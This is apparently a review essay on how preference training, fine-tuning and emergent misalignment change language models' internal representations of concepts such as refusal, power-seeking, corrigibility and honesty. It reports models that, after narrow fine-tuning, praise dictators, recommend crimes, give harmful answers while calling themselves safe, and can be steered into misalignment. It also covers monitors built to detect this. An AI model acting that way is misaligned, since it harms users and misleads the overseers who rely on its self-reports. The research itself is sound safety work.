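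Concepts that LITMUS labels normative shifted 18% more on average than those it labels factual, with mean T1 shifts of 1.74 and 1.47. The gap was 1.8 times the typical spread within a group (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.4). Related concepts also shifted by different amounts, as justice, peace and protest did in OLMo-2-7B.

The largest shift was for "war", which LITMUS labels factual. Moving it to the normative group would widen the gap between the two groups' averages, so the main result doesn't depend on this label. The researchers conclude that torsion tracks how contested a topic is. In OLMo, "faith", "protest" and "extremism" also shifted a lot, while the more obviously dangerous subjects "hate", "fraud" and "drugs" shifted less. That fits their explanation, but they proposed it after seeing the ranking.

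Preference training changed torsion by only 0.002 to 0.008, less than 1% of its starting value of about 0.97 to 0.99. The figures of 1.74 and 1.47 must be on a different scale, which the paper doesn't explain.

The researchers present torsion as unusually good at distinguishing concepts because its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the concepts' scores divided by their mean) was 0.64, compared with 0.21 for a method based on linear directions, 0.14 for linear probes and 0.08 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a general score of how similar two sets of activations are. But when two models are similar, CKA is close to 1 while a measure of change is close to 0, and dividing by a small mean gives a large coefficient. For example, if the 18 concepts had a mean CKA of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.072, the coefficient would be 0.08. Expressed as dissimilarity (1 minus CKA),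 the same data would have a mean of 0.10 and a coefficient of 0.72. The gap between 0.64 and 0.08 may therefore be very weak evidence that torsion is more sensitive than CKA.

The 0.64 is also hard to reconcile with the two averages. If the gap of 0.27 is 1.8 times the spread within each group, that spread is 0.15. With groups of equal size, the coefficient across all the concepts would be

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.15^2+(0.27/2)^2}}{(1.74+1.47)/2}\approx0.13$$

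The 0.64 therefore probably describes a different measurement from the T1 averages.

### How *GRAFT* found a gap of 20 to 46 times

*GRAFT*, a closely related paper, attributes the 0.64 to that other measurement, a secondary torsion measure called T2. It also reports that torsion was 20 to 46 times as large for normative concepts as for factual ones.

T2 measures how unevenly the rotation is distributed. Any skew-symmetric matrix can be broken down into separate rotations in different planes, and the strength of each one is the size of a pair of eigenvalues. T2 is the variance of these sizes. If n eigenvalues are non-zero and their average size is m, then

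$$\mathrm{T1}^2=n\left(m^2+\mathrm{T2}\right)$$

T2 can change while T1 stays the same. Two rotations of strength 1 and 1 give a T1 of 2 and a T2 of 0, while rotations of strength 1.4 and 0.2 give the same T1 but a T2 of 0.36. Preference training could therefore change T2 much more for normative concepts than for factual ones while changing T1 by similar amounts for both. If the factual values are close to zero, a small absolute difference can produce a very large ratio. A 20- to 46-fold gap would also produce a coefficient of variation of about 0.64 if 12 or 13 of the 18 concepts were normative and the concepts within each group were alike.

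*GRAFT* and *MENTIS* may well be consistent, but they don't confirm each other. They have the same number of prompts, the same coefficients for torsion and CKA, and the same peak layers. Both report an AUC of 0.89 for distinguishing safe from unsafe prompts, with the same confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.93. Two independent experiments are unlikely to agree this exactly, so both papers must draw on largely the same results. Their methods may differ in one respect, since *MENTIS* includes an angular measure based on gradients, whereas *GRAFT* describes its whole method as gradient-free.

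### Which models count as "before" and "after"?

The model list in *MENTIS* gives two clearly different checkpoints for only one of the four pairs. For each pair, the table shows the entries in that list, the torsion shifts on safe and unsafe prompts, and the layer where the change was largest.

| Model | Before and after | Shift, safe prompts | Shift, unsafe prompts | Peak layer (standard deviation) |
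|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | SFT, then DPO | 0.0059 | 0.0042 | 29.6 (0.8) |
| Tülu-3-8B | no checkpoints listed | 0.0061 | 0.0042 | 30.1 (1.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | same instruct model for both | 0.0024 | 0.0016 | 20.3 (13.4) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | same instruct model for both | 0.0078 | 0.0045 | 14.2 (3.1) |

When the researchers deliberately compared a model with itself, the shift was below 0.0001. The shifts reported for Llama and Mistral are at least 16 to 78 times as large, so they can't come from running one model twice under identical conditions. The list may name the wrong checkpoint, or the two runs may have differed in some other way, such as prompt format. Without knowing which, we can attribute only the OLMo result to preference training, in this case DPO, with any confidence.

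This also weakens the conclusion that the change peaks at a different depth in each model family. Llama's average peak is layer 20, but the standard deviation is 13 in a 32-layer model, so there was no consistent peak. *GRAFT* suggests that DPO works in fewer dimensions than RLHF. If it used the same four pairs, Llama is the only RLHF model in that comparison, and the same uncertainty about its checkpoints applies.

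### Safe prompts changed more than unsafe ones

In all four pairs, torsion shifted more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones. This is surprising if preference training mainly teaches a model when to refuse. The researchers suggest that unsafe prompts trigger fairly uniform refusals, while a helpful answer to a safe prompt requires broader changes.

The choice of prompts could explain this more simply. Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, introduced LITMUS as a set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts came from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and the unsafe ones from collections of harmful requests and hate speech. For example, a safe prompt asks which planet is called the Red Planet, and an unsafe one asks how to sabotage a car. If the larger version has similar sources, its safe and unsafe prompts also differ in subject and style. *GRAFT*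 reports that the result held after controlling for prompt length and shared words. Those controls help, but a history question and a request for a phishing script would still differ in many other ways.

This problem could also affect the ranking of concepts. "Also" had the largest shift in both OLMo and Mistral, at about 0.008. "Additional" and "helpful" were among the top ten in both models, and OLMo's top ten included "step" and "sources". The researchers think preference training may reorganise the connecting language of helpful explanations. But if such words occur more often in safe prompts, they would have larger shifts for that reason alone. "War" might rank first partly because it appears in ordinary history questions. Comparing the concepts separately within safe and unsafe prompts would show whether the ranking holds.

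### Different preference methods have different effects

The OLMo pair can't show the effects of other kinds of preference training, which vary widely for the distinction between preferred and rejected answers. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to assistants from three families with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and tested how well a linear probe could tell the two kinds of answer apart. For each pair, they took the difference between the two answers' final activations, and the probe had to identify which answer had been subtracted from which.

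Preferences became easier to separate after training with GRPO or with KTO, which learns from individual answers labelled good or bad. PPO (the classic algorithm for RLHF) and SimPO (which resembles DPO without a reference model) mostly preserved the separation. DPO and ORPO reduced it in Llama and Qwen. ORPO also lowered Llama's score on a conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weaker separation in that case may be a symptom of general damage to the model.

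The order of DPO and GRPO was reversed in the earlier experiment with a sycophantic version of Qwen3-8B, where probes for sycophancy did slightly better after DPO and worse after GRPO. The experiments used different data, starting models and concepts, so we can't tell which difference reversed the order. But the reversal means that even a reliable ranking of concepts after DPO might not hold for another method.

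### Training finished assistants on mathematics and code

Elcock and colleagues asked how learning a skill affects a model's existing alignment. They trained the instruct versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on either mathematics problems from the MATH dataset or programming problems from TACO.

Under SFT, the models imitated reference solutions. Under RLVR, they wrote 16 answers to each problem, which an automatic checker scored, and the GRPO algorithm compared each answer's reward R_i with the others in its group:

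$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_G}{\sigma_G}$$

Here μ_G and σ_G are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. When all 16 answers earn the same reward, the comparison doesn't change the model.

The researchers then tested 15 aspects of alignment, from refusing harmful requests to following formatting instructions. Averaging over the two tasks gave 60 results for each training method. They counted a result as equivalent to the original if they could show statistically that the change was smaller than 5 percentage points.

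| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Equivalent to the original | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Uncertain | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

SFT had its largest effects on safety, factuality and controllability (which includes power-seeking and willingness to accept correction). The changes ranged from −26.0 to +18.4 points, with about as many improvements as deteriorations. Learning mathematics or programming by imitation therefore mainly made alignment less predictable rather than uniformly worse. The three shifts under RLVR were all in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more.

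### Refusal and power-seeking shrink, stereotypes stay put

Elcock and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside the models by extracting directions for refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For refusal, they contrasted harmful with harmless prompts. For the other six, they used pairs of similar examples that showed opposite behaviours. They read the activation at the last token before the model would start its answer. For each concept and model, they chose the layer where the two sides were easiest to separate, then calculated the separation ratio.

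SFT clearly reduced the distance between the class averages for refusal and for power-seeking, but left it close to its original value for stereotypes and coordination. RLVR barely changed the distance for any of the seven concepts.

The separation ratio ignores scatter, so a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean the model lost information. Even if the scatter stayed the same, a drop in distance to 87% of its original value would lower an AUROC of 0.99 only to about 0.98, assuming bell curves of equal spread. The researchers measured separability to choose the layers, but they compared only the distances before and after training.

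The uneven pattern is some evidence that SFT didn't simply shrink all activations by the same factor, since that would have shrunk every concept equally. But the researchers read different concepts at different layers, and SFT might shrink activations more at some layers than at others, which could also produce an uneven pattern. Measuring all seven concepts at one layer, or dividing each distance by the scatter at its layer, would rule this out.

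The ratio doesn't detect rotation either, so the stable distances under RLVR can't show whether the model still represents each concept along the same line.

### Is it the method or the amount of training?

RLVR may have changed the models less than SFT partly because its training settings allowed smaller total updates. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each parameter at each step by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps gives a rough limit on how much a parameter could change. On mathematics, this sum was about 0.0035 for SFT (351 steps at an average rate of about 0.00001) and 0.00075 for RLVR (150 steps at 0.000005). The limit was therefore nearly five times as high for SFT on mathematics, and about twice as high on code. Some differences could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran each combination of model, method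 and task only once.

*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) provides separate evidence for the contrast between the methods, though it concerns activations in general and not particular concepts. It compared SFT and GRPO starting from the same pretrained model, without any SFT before GRPO. In a group of channels where correct and incorrect answers have almost the same internal structure, SFT changed which directions made up the group more than GRPO did.

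Elcock and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty could make SFT less disruptive. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with three penalty strengths and compared the results with the original models on 112 more detailed measures of alignment.

| Strength of the KL penalty | Average size of change | Measures that shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 of 112 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 of 112 |
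| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 of 112 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 of 112 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, while the weakest barely reduced it. The penalty pulls the model back towards the original whether a change was good or bad, so it also undid some of SFT's improvements.

Compressed directions moved back towards their original lengths as the penalty grew stronger. Refusal in Qwen2.5-3B recovered slightly, from 0.87 to 0.92, even though the penalty compares the two models' predictions on the mathematical training text, which contains no harmful requests. The penalty probably protected refusal by limiting how much the parameters changed overall.

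RLVR also had a KL penalty, with a strength of only 0.005. The two methods' penalties aren't directly comparable, because they take different forms and act alongside different objectives. But SFT with a penalty 100 times as strong still preserved alignment less well than RLVR, so the penalty alone probably doesn't explain RLVR's stability. Other plausible reasons are that RLVR trained on the model's own answers, used a lower learning rate and ran for fewer steps. Training with each method until the model had changed by the same amount would help separate these explanations.

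### How closely do the internal changes follow behaviour?

For each of the seven concepts, Elcock and colleagues correlated the change in distance with the change in behaviour across trained checkpoints. All seven correlations were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The last column of the table shows how wide the 95% confidence intervals would be if there were only eight independent results, one for each combination of model and task.

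| Concept | Correlation | Published interval | Interval with eight results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 | −0.99 to −0.74 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 | −0.96 to −0.17 |
| Stereotypes | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
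| Coordination | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 | −0.23 to 0.91 |

The standard interval for a correlation r from n independent points is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The published intervals imply about 20 points per concept. But checkpoints made from the same starting model have much in common, and successive checkpoints of a single run have even more, so there are fewer than 20 independent results. The exact number is unknown. If it were eight, three of the seven intervals would include zero. The link for power-seeking would remain strong, and those for refusal, self-awareness and sycophancy would still be likely.

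The difference between the training methods could also produce a correlation by itself. RLVR changed distances and behaviour very little, while SFT often changed both. A graph would then show one cluster of points near zero and another farther away, and a line through the two clusters could fit well even if distance did not predict behaviour among the SFT models. Separate correlations for each method would show whether the relationship holds within each one.

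Two of the correlations are negative. The researchers suggest that the direction for such a concept may represent the absence of the behaviour, but this can't be the reason, because swapping the positive and negative examples reverses the direction without changing the distance between the two sets. They also suggest that the behavioural scores may run the opposite way, which is possible but still leaves the correlations hard to interpret. Lower scores are better on the tests of both power-seeking and coordination, yet one correlation is −0.95 and the other is 0.57. If the researchers treated the signs of both scores alike, a shrinking distance went with better behaviour on one test and worse behaviour on the other. Someone monitoring a model would then have to learn what compression means for each concept rather than treat it as a general warning sign.

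Under SFT, some behaviours, including sycophancy in one example, drifted early and later partly recovered, but the activations kept moving away from the original model's throughout training. A normal behavioural score at the end of training therefore doesn't mean that the representation has returned to where it started.

The ranking also leaves out some of the concepts we would most like to compare. Factuality was among the areas where SFT changed behaviour most, but Elcock and colleagues tested truthfulness and hallucination only through the models' answers. None of their seven directions represents truth or honesty. The seven also don't include a control direction unrelated to alignment, such as prompt length, so the results can't show whether SFT compresses refusal and power-seeking more than it compresses ordinary concepts.

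## Can training on one behaviour move the representations of other concepts?

Elcock and colleagues found that fine-tuning assistants to solve mathematics and programming problems changed how they handled refusal and power-seeking, although the problems involved neither. Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic example: fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The evidence about internal representations comes from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a frontier model in 2024.

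### From insecure code to bad behaviour in general

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws led it to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that such responses originally made up 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

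Training on many other narrow faults has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. It also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, so the cause can't simply be damage to that training. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, found that making a model unlearn refusals in a narrow area can also cause it.

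### Seven traits during fine-tuning

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven traits in the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that told the model to show the trait and five that told it to do the opposite. They combined each prompt with 30 questions and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token before the reply as the trait's direction. Every 10 steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. Because all the directions come from the original model, this method can't show whether the directions themselves changed during fine-tuning.

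The seven readings tended to move together. Across 48 runs on four datasets, a single axis explained 78.6% of the variation. The table gives each trait's weight on that axis and the direction fine-tuning moved it.

| Trait | Weight | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.60 | down |
| Helpfulness | 0.52 | down |
| Honesty | 0.30 | down |
| Corrigibility | 0.21 | down |
| Sycophancy | −0.21 | up |
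| Confidence | −0.31 | up |
| Power-seeking | −0.31 | up |

Every trait was affected, but harmlessness has nearly three times the weight of corrigibility or sycophancy. The weights describe the overall pattern, and individual runs could differ. For example, power-seeking moved little in most runs.

Much of this movement also occurs in harmless training. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The researchers also trained each model on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the safe answers moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous ones, yet no model trained on safe answers gave misaligned replies more than 0.5% of the time. A large shift in the readings does not by itself show that a model has become misaligned.

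To detect misalignment, Nghiem and colleagues fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) for each model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven readings. They tested the forests on 468 checkpoints from three datasets that were not used for fitting, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The AUROC was 0.989. The forests missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones. Forests that instead used seven directions for concepts such as formality and humour missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and those that used random directions missed 43.9%.

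The alignment-related readings carry useful information, but the monitor's success doesn't show that seven separate concepts changed. The monitor missed only 6 dangerous checkpoints when honesty was its only input, and a measure of how far the average activation had moved, regardless of direction, reached an AUROC of 0.959. The monitor also rarely gave advance warning. It raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in only 4 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. It missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until the researchers refitted it on that model's data.

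### Persona vectors and persona features

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as "evil". The researchers found each vector by comparing a model's activations under a system prompt that calls for the trait with those under a prompt that calls for its opposite. They used the vectors to predict, monitor and reduce the changes in character that fine-tuning causes. To predict a change, they projected the training answers onto the vector before training. If the answers lie further towards "evil" than the model's own answers to the same prompts, training on them should shift the model towards "evil".

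Nghiem and colleagues used an "evil" vector as a competing monitor. It missed only 8 dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 64 safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.939. The test covered detection during training, not prediction from the data alone.

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for features related to misalignment without choosing any traits in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from pretraining text. They then compared each feature's average strength before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that might draw out bad behaviour. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose strength rose most and kept the ten with the strongest control over misalignment.

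The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona", activates most strongly on the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine features represent sarcasm or satirical bad advice. These interventions are good causal evidence that GPT-4o already had features that can produce broad misalignment.

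Activity in the toxic persona feature was also an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, while the measured rate of misaligned answers was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared by the time bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, to exclude changes caused by the subject matter. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. However, most of the 200 features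 that changed most had no obvious connection with alignment.

Steering with one jailbreak feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. About a fifth of the features the researchers selected from a set of 200 could produce misalignment, whereas random features from that set almost never did. But how much a feature increased during fine-tuning did not predict its effect when steered. Ranking concepts by how much training changes them may therefore be a poor way to identify which changes cause the new behaviour.

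### Do differently misaligned models share representations?

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad data, then asked each resulting model whether it was more like a harmful AI system or a safe one. The models trained on financial, medical and extreme-sports advice chose the harmful description in 96 to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the safe one. Yet in ten attempts at each question, these three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively.

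The researchers extracted two directions from each model. A harm direction separated the model's harmful answers from its harmless ones, and a self-assessment direction separated its descriptions of itself as misaligned from those as aligned. The two directions were almost at right angles in every model. Harm probes had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.95 in the model they came from, with the best results in the middle layers. Harm probes trained on one fine-tuned model and tested on another beat chance in all 30 combinations, and self-assessment probes transferred even better.

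Directions again did not have to be identical to transfer successfully. The self-assessment directions of the insecure-code and financial models had an average cosine of only 0.13, compared with 0.89 for the legal and security models. The harm directions did not group neatly by whether a model called itself harmful or safe. The medical model's harm direction had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models, even though it described itself in the opposite way.

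These results are compatible with a shared representation of harm, but the harm probes might transfer for a simpler reason. Every model answered the same 350 questions, so a probe could partly be detecting which questions tend to provoke harmful answers. All six models also began from the same assistant, so some similarity is likely. The researchers describe this analysis as preliminary.

### What realignment restores

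In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied how a misaligned model's description of itself changes when further training reverses the misalignment. Their evidence is purely behavioural. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them again on correct answers or secure code. They scored the models' answers for harm, asked the models to choose between harmless and harmful intentions, and had them rate themselves on scales such as good to evil. All scores run from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, and the averages before fine-tuning were close to 0.

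| Measure | Trivia, misaligned | Trivia, realigned | Code, misaligned | Code, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-assessment | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Realignment brought the trivia models' stated intentions and self-descriptions most of the way back to where they started, but their answers remained much more harmful than they were originally. The measures aren't directly comparable, because the harm score uses the worst of ten answers. Even so, an improvement in how a model describes itself is weak evidence that its behaviour has fully recovered. Recovery was better in the full-sized GPT-4.1, where the trivia model's harm score fell from 0.80 to 0.18. In the smallest model trained on code, the score rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23.

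Good behaviour can evidently spread from narrow training too. Wang and colleagues found that just 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of GPT-4o to 0.1%, and the same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer training on each, the model trained on health answers was still more likely to show the original fault, writing insecure code, than the one trained on secure code.

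Some rapid realignment may be due to the style of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice could not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent speed disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The researchers also looked for a sudden turn in the fine-tuned parameters, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, but it did not consistently accompany the change in behaviour.

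### Overlapping concepts or a selected character?

One explanation for the spread is that concept directions overlap. If fine-tuning moves activations a distance δ along the direction for trait j, the reading for trait i changes by

$$\Delta s_i=\delta\,\cos\theta_{ij}$$

where θ_ij is the angle between the two directions. This predicts that concepts move in proportion to their overlap with whatever the training changed, and that concepts at right angles to it stay put. Some overlap is common, as Scherbakov and colleagues found among their 1,036 concept vectors.

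Alternatively, training may select a character. Pretraining text contains many characters whose traits go together, and someone who deliberately gives bad medical advice is likely to be dishonest or malicious in other ways. Making such a character more active helps the model predict the bad advice, but also brings out the character's other traits. Anthropic's researchers call a general account of this kind the persona selection model. It predicts that traits belonging to one character should change together even if the directions representing them don't overlap, and that the intent behind the training examples should matter as well as their content.

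Nghiem and colleagues' measurements allow a rough test of overlap. Averaged over the four models, the cosine between two desirable traits was about 0.35, and between a desirable and an undesirable trait about −0.34. If fine-tuning had moved the activations only along the harmlessness direction, the other desirable traits would have fallen by about 0.35 times as much as harmlessness, and the undesirable ones would have risen by about 0.34 times as much. The measured ratios on the main axis average 0.57 and 0.46. Overlap could account for more than half of the joint movement, and perhaps a larger share if harmlessness overlaps with the other traits more than the average pair does.

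Part of the overlap comes from the definitions. One of the prompts for the opposite of power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible", which helps make the power-seeking and corrigibility directions opposed. The single main axis remained dominant within each model after the researchers mathematically removed the overlap between traits, so overlap can't be the only reason for the axis. But this doesn't show that the axis represents a character, since harmless training also moved some models along it.

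The evidence that intent matters is weak for models the size of Qwen2.5-14B. The comparison between insecure code and the same code for a security course seems to favour the character explanation, because only the apparent intent differs, but Nadaf could not reproduce the difference in this model's answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The insecure version did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the educational version at the very first training step, but ordinary chat data pushed harder still.

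Nadaf's main experiment provides stronger evidence that the relevant structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf had the same model read an answer twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once with the speaker described as cautious. Because the answer itself was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf used these differences to define a small set of directions for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The four sets overlapped hundreds of times more than random sets would.

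Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The directions partly overlap with the Assistant Axis, but leaving the overlapping part in place made no difference. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't separate learning that advice from the spread of misalignment to other answers. Both explanations remain possible, because recklessness could be a type of character or a trait that overlaps with many others.

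Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful fine-tuning does not completely change a model's character. In six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, they used the activations from before the fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training data. The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to that centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. A system prompt that asked for an evil character produced no such pattern. The correlation compares averages over groups of prompts at the best layer, so distance would predict the answer to an individual prompt less well. The result is still hard to reconcile with an evil character that appears equally in every situation, but it would be consistent with one that only some prompts bring out.

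Li and colleagues also found that misalignment doesn't always have a common direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Format seems to be part of the reason, because in Qwen2.5-32B, just rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the cosine similarity to 0.46. The models may still share some components, since *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention-head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model it studied.

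Both explanations have the most trouble accounting for the models that misdescribed themselves. If training produced a single malicious character, a model's behaviour and its description of itself should change together, but they did not after training on insecure code, legal advice or security advice. If overlap were the cause, directions at right angles should not affect each other, but behaviour and self-description changed together after training on financial, medical and extreme-sports advice, even though the two directions were almost at right angles in those models too. This makes it more plausible that training amplifies several partly independent groups of traits, and that the data determine which ones. Wang and colleagues' results also support this, because steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature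 could produce the errors.

Misbehaviour trained in one subject is likely to spread to others, but not certain to. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that if training includes a KL penalty, a model can learn to misbehave only in the trained subject. Without the penalty, the model learns to misbehave more generally, because that solution fits the training data better and is less sensitive to small disturbances. Any overlap between concepts must therefore be small enough that a model can learn one fault without the others.

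## Does training change the concepts themselves or the connections that use them?

Fine-tuning on bad advice made GPT-4o misbehave partly by activating features that the model already had. Training can also change how later layers use a concept without changing how active the concept is. The evidence comes from open models with 355 million to 9 billion parameters and from Anthropic's reports on several of its frontier models.

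### The same activation with a different effect

Suppose that an activation's component along the harmfulness direction, a, is 2 for a certain harmful request and 0 for an ordinary one. A later layer multiplies this component by a weight w, and the model refuses with probability

$$P(\text{refuse})=\sigma(wa-2)$$

where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, as in a logistic probe. If training raises w from 0.5 to 2, the chance of refusing the harmful request rises from σ(−1), or 27%, to σ(2), or 88%. The chance of refusing the ordinary request stays at 12%. A probe on the earlier layer gives exactly the same readings before and after, so its direction, AUROC and average score don't change.

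Training could produce the same behaviour by leaving w at 0.5 and raising the component on the harmful request from 2 to 8. A probe would detect that change. Steering also distinguishes the two cases, because adding 1 to the component raises the input to σ by 2 if the connection has changed but only by 0.5 if it hasn't.

The answer depends on which layer we examine, because changing a connection also changes the activations in later layers. If a concept looks the same at layer 12 but different at layer 20, training may have changed only the connections between those layers.

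### How DPO reduces toxic language

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, made an early attempt to trace such a change through a model's weights. They studied GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, whose combined output is

$$\sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here x is the activation that enters the neurons, k_i is the pattern that neuron i detects, and v_i is the vector it adds to the residual stream. The function g is close to zero for negative inputs, so a neuron has little effect unless x points partly in the direction of k_i.

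The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then found the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them while the model generated text reduced an automatic toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every weight vector, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. The toxic neurons fired less because the activations reaching them had shifted away from the patterns they detect.

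Tiny changes in many earlier neurons can add up to such a shift. The 18 layers before a given neuron might contain about 74,000 neurons. If training made each of them lower x·k_i by 0.00002, x·k_i would fall by about 1.5 in total, which would push an input of 1 below zero and leave the neuron nearly inactive.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. When they multiplied the key vectors (k_i) of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. This shows that the neurons still worked, but such a large intervention doesn't prove that DPO reduced toxicity by avoiding them.

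Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation in four models. They took each original model and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores. The last column shows the scores when they did the same for every neuron whose contribution to toxicity had fallen during DPO.

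| Model | Original | After DPO | Toxic neurons changed | All toxicity-reducing neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
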